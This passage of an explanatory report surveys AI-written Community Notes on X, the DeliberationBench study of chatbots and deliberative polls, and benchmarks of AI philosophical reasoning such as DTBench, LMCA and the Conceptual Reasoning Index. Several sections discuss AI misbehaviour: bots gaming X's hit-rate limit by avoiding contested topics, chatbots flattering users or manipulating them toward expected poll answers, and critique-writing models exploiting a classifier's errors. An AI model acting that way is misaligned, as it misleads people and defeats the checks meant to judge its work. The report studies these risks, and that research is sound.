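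*AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform* summarizes a study by the R Street think tank that is more favorable to AI. AI writers produced 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of the notes X showed. This is compatible with Li and Bakker's figures because people can write notes on obscure posts that few others will rate, while AI writers mostly get posts that users have already complained about. Comparing notes on the same post removes much of that advantage. The raters' most common complaint in the R Street study was that AI notes were unnecessary, often because the post hadn't made a factual claim.

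One AI bot has had more Community Notes shown on X than the leading human contributor, but a smaller share of its notes succeed. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, Mantzarlis (2025) counted 1,143 notes written in less than three months by the bot, which has the randomly assigned pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle. X showed 174 of them, or 15%. The leading human contributor wrote 443 notes, and X showed 105 of them, or 24%.

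The same bot also wrote a note, never approved, that falsely dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017, when the protest had happened that month. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), only some users could see the draft, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. The error reached the public even though the voting system had worked as X intended. A philosophy tool that showed people draft objections before anyone had checked them could have the same problem.

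### X's own writer takes over

AI notes spread quickly after Young's announcement. In November 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. By early February, the AI share was about 23%, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*. Their publication, Indicator, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June, X's own bot, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself.

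Other developers can also enter. Miller and colleagues count 65 accounts that started the admission process, 32 that went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 that remained active. To keep bots from flooding the volunteers, X limits each one according to its hit rate:

Hit rate = (approved notes − notes judged unhelpful) / all notes with a result or enough ratings

A bot with 100 such notes, of which 15 win approval and 5 get the unhelpful label, has a hit rate of 10% and can publish 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can publish 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on nearly the same measure, so a bot that matched them could publish about five a day.

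The Community Writer is designed around this limit. It predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note and skips most of the others. Two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's language model, each draft up to three notes, and further checks reject the weak ones. After publication, another program monitors the ratings and can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings. In June, the bot produced over half of the notes X showed while using 22% of volunteers' ratings.

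This resembles Leong's direct approach to training wise advisers, and a model could again learn to please its raters. Community Notes offers some protection, since a note that flatters one side will fail with the other. But a bot can also raise its hit rate by avoiding subjects on which the two sides won't agree. The prediction step passes only 17% of the candidate posts in X's largest stream. That stream includes 73% of the posts on which a human note won approval, and only 56% remain after the prediction step. Human writers still cover posts that the bot skips, and 30% of the posts with an approved note in June had no AI note.

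Most philosophical questions would fail a test of this kind, because thoughtful people have long disagreed about them. It could still work for narrower judgments. For example, defenders and critics of the Chinese room argument might agree that a paper misquotes Searle, even though they disagree about whether he was right.

The growth in AI notes also limits how much credit Young's funders can claim. Their money may well have caused his bot to exist, but X had already decided to let AI write notes, and by November eight accounts were doing so. The funders probably brought the first approved note forward by weeks, which fits Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's estimate for tools that are obviously attractive to build. The early work may also have taught X something about running the system, though nobody has measured that.

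### Chatbots and deliberative polls

An AI that changes your mind may have informed you or manipulated you. Carlsmith worries about this distinction. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to test for it by using deliberative polls as their standard, so that they don't first have to agree on the right political opinions.

In a deliberative poll, researchers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some policies. The citizens then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the same questions again. The change in their average answer suggests how the wider public's views would shift if people had time to consider the subject. Hewitt and colleagues reason that if talking to a chatbot moves people in the same direction, its influence is probably more like information than manipulation.

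They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about chatbots, and others covered taxes, benefits, elections, climate and energy. They then ran a randomized experiment:

1. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and gave each person one of 12 groups of proposals to rate from 0 to 10.
2. They assigned each person to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.
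3. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel.
4. Everyone rated the proposals again, and the researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, though some of that is the normal variation that occurs when people take the same survey twice.

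The changes tended to match those in the polls. If there were no real relationship, a match at least this close would occur about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the chatbot questions. Hewitt and colleagues found no such relationship in the control group, and take this as evidence that talking about the issue made the difference.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks because the control group had only about 85 people per group of proposals, compared with about 255 in the discussion group. The control group's averages were therefore noisier, and a real relationship would have been harder to see. A clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

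A match with the polls could also come from the models' training data, which probably includes many of the arguments that went into the briefing material, and perhaps reports of the polls themselves. That would explain why the models shift people's views in similar directions, but it wouldn't show that they do it fairly. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot and a group of citizens may change minds in quite different ways.

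The chatbots clearly differed from the polls in their effect on the partisan gap. Deliberation in the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on average, while the chatbot conversations left the gap about the same. The overall spread of opinion had shrunk in the polls but grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, by about 0.1, though this growth wasn't clearly larger than in the control group.

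Talking to a chatbot could move average opinion in the same direction as a poll does, yet leave people further apart. Suppose two people rate a proposal 4 and 6. After a poll, they might both choose 6. After talking to a chatbot, the first might stay at 4 and the second might go up to 8. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but the gap doubles after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more often than a stranger with opposing views would. They didn't test this, but a flip test of the kind Forethought proposed could.

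The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, even though people liked some of them much more than others. People rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, and rated DeepSeek V3.1 highly for being accurate, compelling and enjoyable. Funders of reasoning tools may therefore learn little from users' ratings about how a tool affects users' beliefs.

It also limits the benchmark's use for choosing between models. Testing each model on about 680 participants is cheap for an AI company, but that may be too few to detect small differences. All six companies have since released newer models, which may perform differently. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls. A model could learn to push people toward the expected answer by any effective method, including the manipulation that the benchmark is supposed to detect.

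Researchers could apply the same method to a philosophical question. They might have people discuss the moral status of AI systems with one another and with philosophers who disagree, record how their opinions changed, and then test whether a chatbot changed other people's opinions in the same way. The researchers would learn something about how the chatbot influences people, but not whether the people in the original discussion had reached the right answer.

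### The Cosmos grants and other programs

*DeliberationBench* had three sources of funding: the Future of Life Foundation, a grant from the Institute for Humane Studies, and a joint grant from the Cosmos Institute and FIRE, a free-speech organization. It is hard to say what difference any one of them made, because the experiment might have gone ahead with only two, perhaps with fewer participants or models.

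The Cosmos Institute and FIRE run a regular grant track for projects on AI and truth-seeking. The institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* describes a demonstration day where its latest group of grantees presented research findings and prototypes, including new benchmarks, classifiers and an encyclopedia. The Cosmos grants may be closer to philosophy than the Future of Life Foundation's call was, since radical ethical disagreement is a philosophical subject. A demonstration shows that a prototype runs, but not that people use it regularly.

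A hackathon is a much cheaper way than a fellowship to find out what people can build. The funding platform Manifund and Stuhlmüller's company Elicit held one on using AI for better truth-seeking. About 40 people took part, the judges assessed nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000. The prizes came to about $1,100 per project judged, less than one week of the lowest stipend in the 2025 fellowship. In his opening speech, before anyone had built anything, Stuhlmüller said the reason for holding the event was that the area was important and tractable.

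Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt during a 2026 research fellowship led by AI Safety South Africa. It is a public platform where AI representatives deliberate for people who can't attend a discussion, such as a tenants' committee meeting about a rent increase. They describe it in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* and call it the first of its kind.

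Habermolt raises Manley's question about whether an AI should help people think or think for them. Someone who sends an AI representative saves time but misses the arguments that might have changed their mind. The purpose of a deliberative poll is for people to hear those arguments. A good trial would have people send a representative and also attend the discussion themselves, then check how often each person and their representative ended up with the same position.

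### What has lasted

None of these tools is designed to answer a philosophical question. *DeliberationBench* comes closest, because Hewitt and colleagues had to argue for a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate. They made that argument themselves, and the experiment measured how conversations with the models affected people's opinions, so it didn't test whether an AI could have made the argument.

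According to an early-2026 reply on Forethought's newsletter, several projects were continuing, and the Future of Life Foundation was considering more fellowships but still uncertain.

Young had hoped to raise money for an organization that would improve his bot and bring the Community Notes algorithm to other social networks. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues cited his announcement as an example of independent developers' work on AI notes, but they did not say whether his bot was among the 19 accounts still active. Hewitt and colleagues released their paper in March 2026, five months after the fellowship ended, and published their code and data. Another team could now repeat the experiment on current models for little more than the cost of recruiting participants.

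## Tests of how well AI systems do philosophy

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt suggested a "science of philosophy" that would test AI models on new questions, with the answers held back, to find out which prompts, training methods or supporting software work best. He also asked how fast models were improving at philosophy compared with other tasks, and whether techniques that help with other reasoning help as much with philosophy. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, have since published tests that partly answer his questions.

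It is hard to test AI systems on open philosophical questions, such as whether people have free will, because there is no established answer to hold back. Questions that philosophers have more or less settled are a poor substitute, because a model's training data probably covers them. Testing a single skill, such as cross-context deduction, avoids the problem but doesn't show how much that skill matters to philosophy.

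### Newcomb-like problems

Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, has many questions with definite answers, even though its experts disagree about the fundamentals. Their best-known dispute concerns Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor put in the million only if it predicted that you would take the opaque box alone.

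Causal decision theory recommends whatever act will cause the best result. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque one. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about what you will get. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected amounts are:

Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

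Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* extends the term to any situation in which your choice is correlated with the outcome other than through its physical effects. Voting may be a realistic case, since some other voters probably think as you do. An AI model could face such problems often, because a company can run thousands of copies of it, and each copy's decision is evidence of what the others will do. The acausal trade that worried Cotton-Barratt depends on the same kind of reasoning.

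In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues produced a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems in decision theory. He has since written most of the multiple-choice questions in DTBench, Redwood's current test. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, 407 of the test's 537 questions are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. These have no agreed answer and don't count toward a model's score.

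One example of a capability question is what evidential decision theory recommends if the predictor is right only 50.01% of the time. Taking only the opaque box then yields $500,100 on average and taking both boxes yields $500,900, so the theory recommends taking both. Both sides of the dispute would accept this answer, because it follows from the theory whether or not the theory is right.

Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently checked the answer to every question, so a perfect model should score close to 100%. Random guessing would score 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, so the capability questions no longer distinguish much between the best models. A model that can work out almost perfectly what each theory recommends may still follow the wrong theory.

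Ordinary training may also influence which theory a model prefers. Suppose two copies of a model play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. When half the copies cooperate, a cooperator averages 1.5 points and a defector averages 3. A common training method reinforces whatever scores above the group's average, so it reinforces defection and the reasoning that led to it. Eventually all the copies may defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

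*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment of this kind, in which the model Kimi K2.6 favored causal decision theory more after the training. The post calls for measurements in more realistic settings, so the size of the effect outside such games is unknown. If the effect is large there, developers could change a model's position on a philosophical dispute without intending to. A DTBench score wouldn't reveal that change, which is an example of the gap between capability and disposition that Carlsmith described.

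### From flawed critiques to rated ones

In early 2025, Oesterheld, Cooper and contest judge Linh Chi Nguyen advertised a broader project through the Future Impact Group's part-time fellowship. They wanted to make AIs able to do research on decision theory, rather than just train them to follow whichever theory the researchers favored. According to the group, fellows would help build a dataset of critiques of philosophical arguments, each labeled good or bad. Most of the critiques would be flawed on purpose. The team would then train an AI to classify critiques, and might later use this classifier to train another model to write them.

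The three warned applicants that publication might be limited. The work could overlap with general capabilities research, and a benchmark becomes less useful once it is public, since models may train on the answers.

The plan seems to have led to a dataset called LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The paper was written in September 2025 and released the following July. The dataset covers AI safety, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics as well as decision theory. Its critiques are not mostly flawed by design, and the experiments prompt existing models to act as judges instead of training a classifier. The warning about publication proved accurate. The paper includes sample critiques and scoring instructions, but Epoch AI notes that the dataset is available only on request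 from Redwood.

Recchia's datasets mostly cover subjects with accepted answers. Cooper and colleagues chose questions with no accessible answer and no agreed method for finding one, and asked people to rate arguments instead of conclusions. For example, nobody can prove that utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being, is right or wrong. But both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is almost irrelevant to a defense of the theory that covers only finite amounts.

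Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
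| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Suppose a position rests on two independent reasons, each 50% likely to be true and each enough on its own to establish the conclusion. The conclusion is then 75% likely. If one reason is false, the figure falls to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only that reason has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique succeeds completely, its strength is 1. Raters multiply centrality by strength, which gives 0.33 here, then adjust the result for qualities such as insight and clarity to reach an overall score. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, even if most philosophers agree with it.

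### A mistake by Claude Opus 4

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral "ought" from purely factual premises. The argument runs as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone can report that Ann believes in ghosts without claiming that ghosts exist. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects to the second premise, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The experts gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

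Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 and praised its precision. It correctly wrote that the premise describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt prevented some but not all of these failures.

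Opus 4 is an old model now, but the example shows why fluent philosophy is hard to grade. The model used the right vocabulary and went through every scale in order, so a reader who didn't notice the mistake would probably have found the explanation convincing.

### How far the experts agree

LMCA works only if experts agree about arguments more than they agree about conclusions. To test this, four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Afterward, they differed by more than 0.3 on only three of the critiques that had divided them most. They agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

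Most of the disagreements arose because raters read a text differently. For example, one position holds that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique replies that selecting the embryo harms nobody, because a different child would otherwise have been born. Many people find this reply intuitive, but philosophers have published strong objections to it. The raters sometimes disagreed about whether to score the reply as it first appears or in light of those objections.

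One of the three lasting disagreements came from a clash of intuitions. The position under critique is that lacking money doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people reduces freedom. According to the critique, if one person is born without legs and the government removes another person's legs at birth, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

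These results support grading arguments, but the raters were a small group with similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more. The project also assumes that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. That is plausible, since philosophers reach conclusions by considering arguments, but a model might judge every critique correctly and still weigh a whole debate badly.

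### How the models of 2025 compared

The paper measures how far a judge's ratings are from Cooper's. Half of this error comes from the overall score and half from the other scales, and a perfect match would score 0. GPT-5 was the best model on this measure, but each of the other main raters was closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was on the same critiques:

| Human rater | Critiques compared | Human's average error | GPT-5's average error |
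|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

On another measure, a model only has to pick the better of two critiques of the same position, and it loses more for bigger mistakes. If Cooper rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that picks the worse one loses 0.02, but if she rates them 0.9 and 0.1, it loses 0.8. GPT-5 lost 0.080 on average, just under half the 0.173 lost by random guessing. The weakest models did no better than random guessing.

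Cotton-Barratt asked which techniques help. One candidate is letting a model "think" at length before answering, which had greatly improved performance in mathematics and coding. In LMCA it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by a small amount. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with extra thinking, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can improve the ratings. They guess that models had learned to think mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill didn't carry over. The comparison covers models from 2025, so it may not hold for today's.

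A model judging the critiques could also seem better at philosophy than it is by recognizing who wrote each one, since AI-written critiques in the dataset tend to be weak and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong. Testers could check for this by having a model rewrite all the critiques in the same style and seeing whether the judges' scores fall.

### When most critiques are bad

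Even an accurate judge can be unreliable when good critiques are rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 critiques of a philosophy paper, and 10% of them are good. A classifier then sorts them, and is right 85% of the time about both good and bad critiques. These figures are only an illustration, but they give the following results:

| | Classifier approves | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
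| Good critiques | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Bad critiques | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 approved critiques are good, or about 39%. An author who trusted the classifier would spend most of their time answering bad objections. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad critiques would make the classifier look much more trustworthy than it would be in use, because 85% of the critiques it approved would be good.

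The classifier's rejections are far more reliable, since about 98% of the critiques it rejects are bad. A journal could use it to cut the pile from 1,000 critiques to 220 and have a philosopher read the rest. Nobody would see the 15 good critiques it rejected, and one of them might refute the paper. To make 90% of the approved critiques good without human help, the classifier would have to be right nearly 99% of the time.

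A second classifier would help a lot if it made different mistakes. If two classifiers with 85% accuracy erred independently and both had to approve a critique, 78% of the approved critiques would be good. But models trained on similar texts probably share many errors, and both might misclassify a critique like the one about Aunt Dahlia's belief.

The problem gets worse if developers use the classifier to train a model to write critiques, as the 2025 plan suggested. The model is rewarded when the classifier approves its critiques, so it will tend to produce more of the bad ones that the classifier wrongly accepts. Developers would need people to check new critiques regularly and add the classifier's mistakes to its training data. An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short critique.

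### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Redwood's researchers, working with Anthropic, combined it with DTBench and a test called ACCoRD to make the Conceptual Reasoning Index. They mainly want to help with AI safety. Cooper argues that much AI safety work concerns systems more capable than any human, with no past cases to learn from, and that people may have to get some decisions right the first time.

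| Test | Weight in the index | What a model does | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates critiques, which researchers compare with experts' ratings | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences, which should be consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers capability questions about Newcomb-like problems | About 100 |

Like the flip tests that Forethought proposed, ACCoRD doesn't need anyone to know the right answer. For example, researchers might ask one copy of a model how likely it is that fish are conscious, and another copy how likely it is that fish are conscious and can suffer. The second probability can't be higher than the first, so answers of 40% and 60% are inconsistent. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand, out of nearly 14,000 that models generated. Consistency is only a minimum standard, because a model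 could pass this check without any reasoning about fish by answering 50% to both questions.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score as of 10 August 2026, with 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91. Top scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to start approaching LMCA's ceiling in about a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after these results, so the top score may already be higher.

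LMCA's current score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, so its ceiling of 85 doesn't mean 85% accuracy. A model can have a high correlation but be too generous. Suppose experts rate three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is perfect, but a journal that approved every critique rated above 0.55 would approve two using the model's ratings and none using the experts'. Anyone who used a model for review would have to adjust its ratings first.

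Anthropic helped make the index, and an Anthropic model leads it. This doesn't prove bias, and an OpenAI model led the 2025 rankings, but outside checks would be valuable. Epoch AI also publishes the scores, but takes them from the index's own leaderboard.

At least one other group has used the dataset. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes tests of several open models on 747 of the critiques, using one person's ratings as the standard. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers hit the length limit before the model finished reasoning, so the researchers quadrupled the limit for the Qwen models and tested them on a smaller set of 324 critiques. A low score in the original test would have reflected the length limit as well as the model's judgment.

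### Grading ordinary writing

Few people write arguments in the tidy form that LMCA uses. As part of the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship, Matt Brooks and a collaborator collected two years of posts and comments from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, and tried several kinds of analysis on them, including AI grading of how well people reason. Brooks says he had no clear goal and tried whatever seemed interesting, so the work is more exploration than test.

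A forum provides thousands of real arguments along with readers' votes on them, and using those votes is much cheaper than paying experts to rate the arguments. But readers may vote for a post because it is useful, funny or written by someone they admire. If an AI's grades matched the votes, it might only have learned what the forum's readers like. A better test would have experts rate a hundred random posts without seeing the votes, then check whether the AI's grades or the votes were closer to the experts' ratings.

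### The contrast with mathematics

AI has made faster measurable progress in mathematics than in philosophy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest mathematics tests. Scores on that test and the Conceptual Reasoning Index aren't directly comparable, but the best models have more room to improve on the index.

Mathematicians can also check work that is too long or difficult for people to read with confidence. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, and the result doesn't depend on how interesting the theorem is or how well the proof is written. Developers can run the same check millions of times during training, whereas LMCA contains 2,140 expert ratings in total.

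Some parts of philosophy, such as Thornley's theorems, allow the same kind of check. If an AI claimed that no voting rule can satisfy four particular fairness conditions, a proof checker could confirm that the conditions conflict, but people would still have to decide which one to give up.
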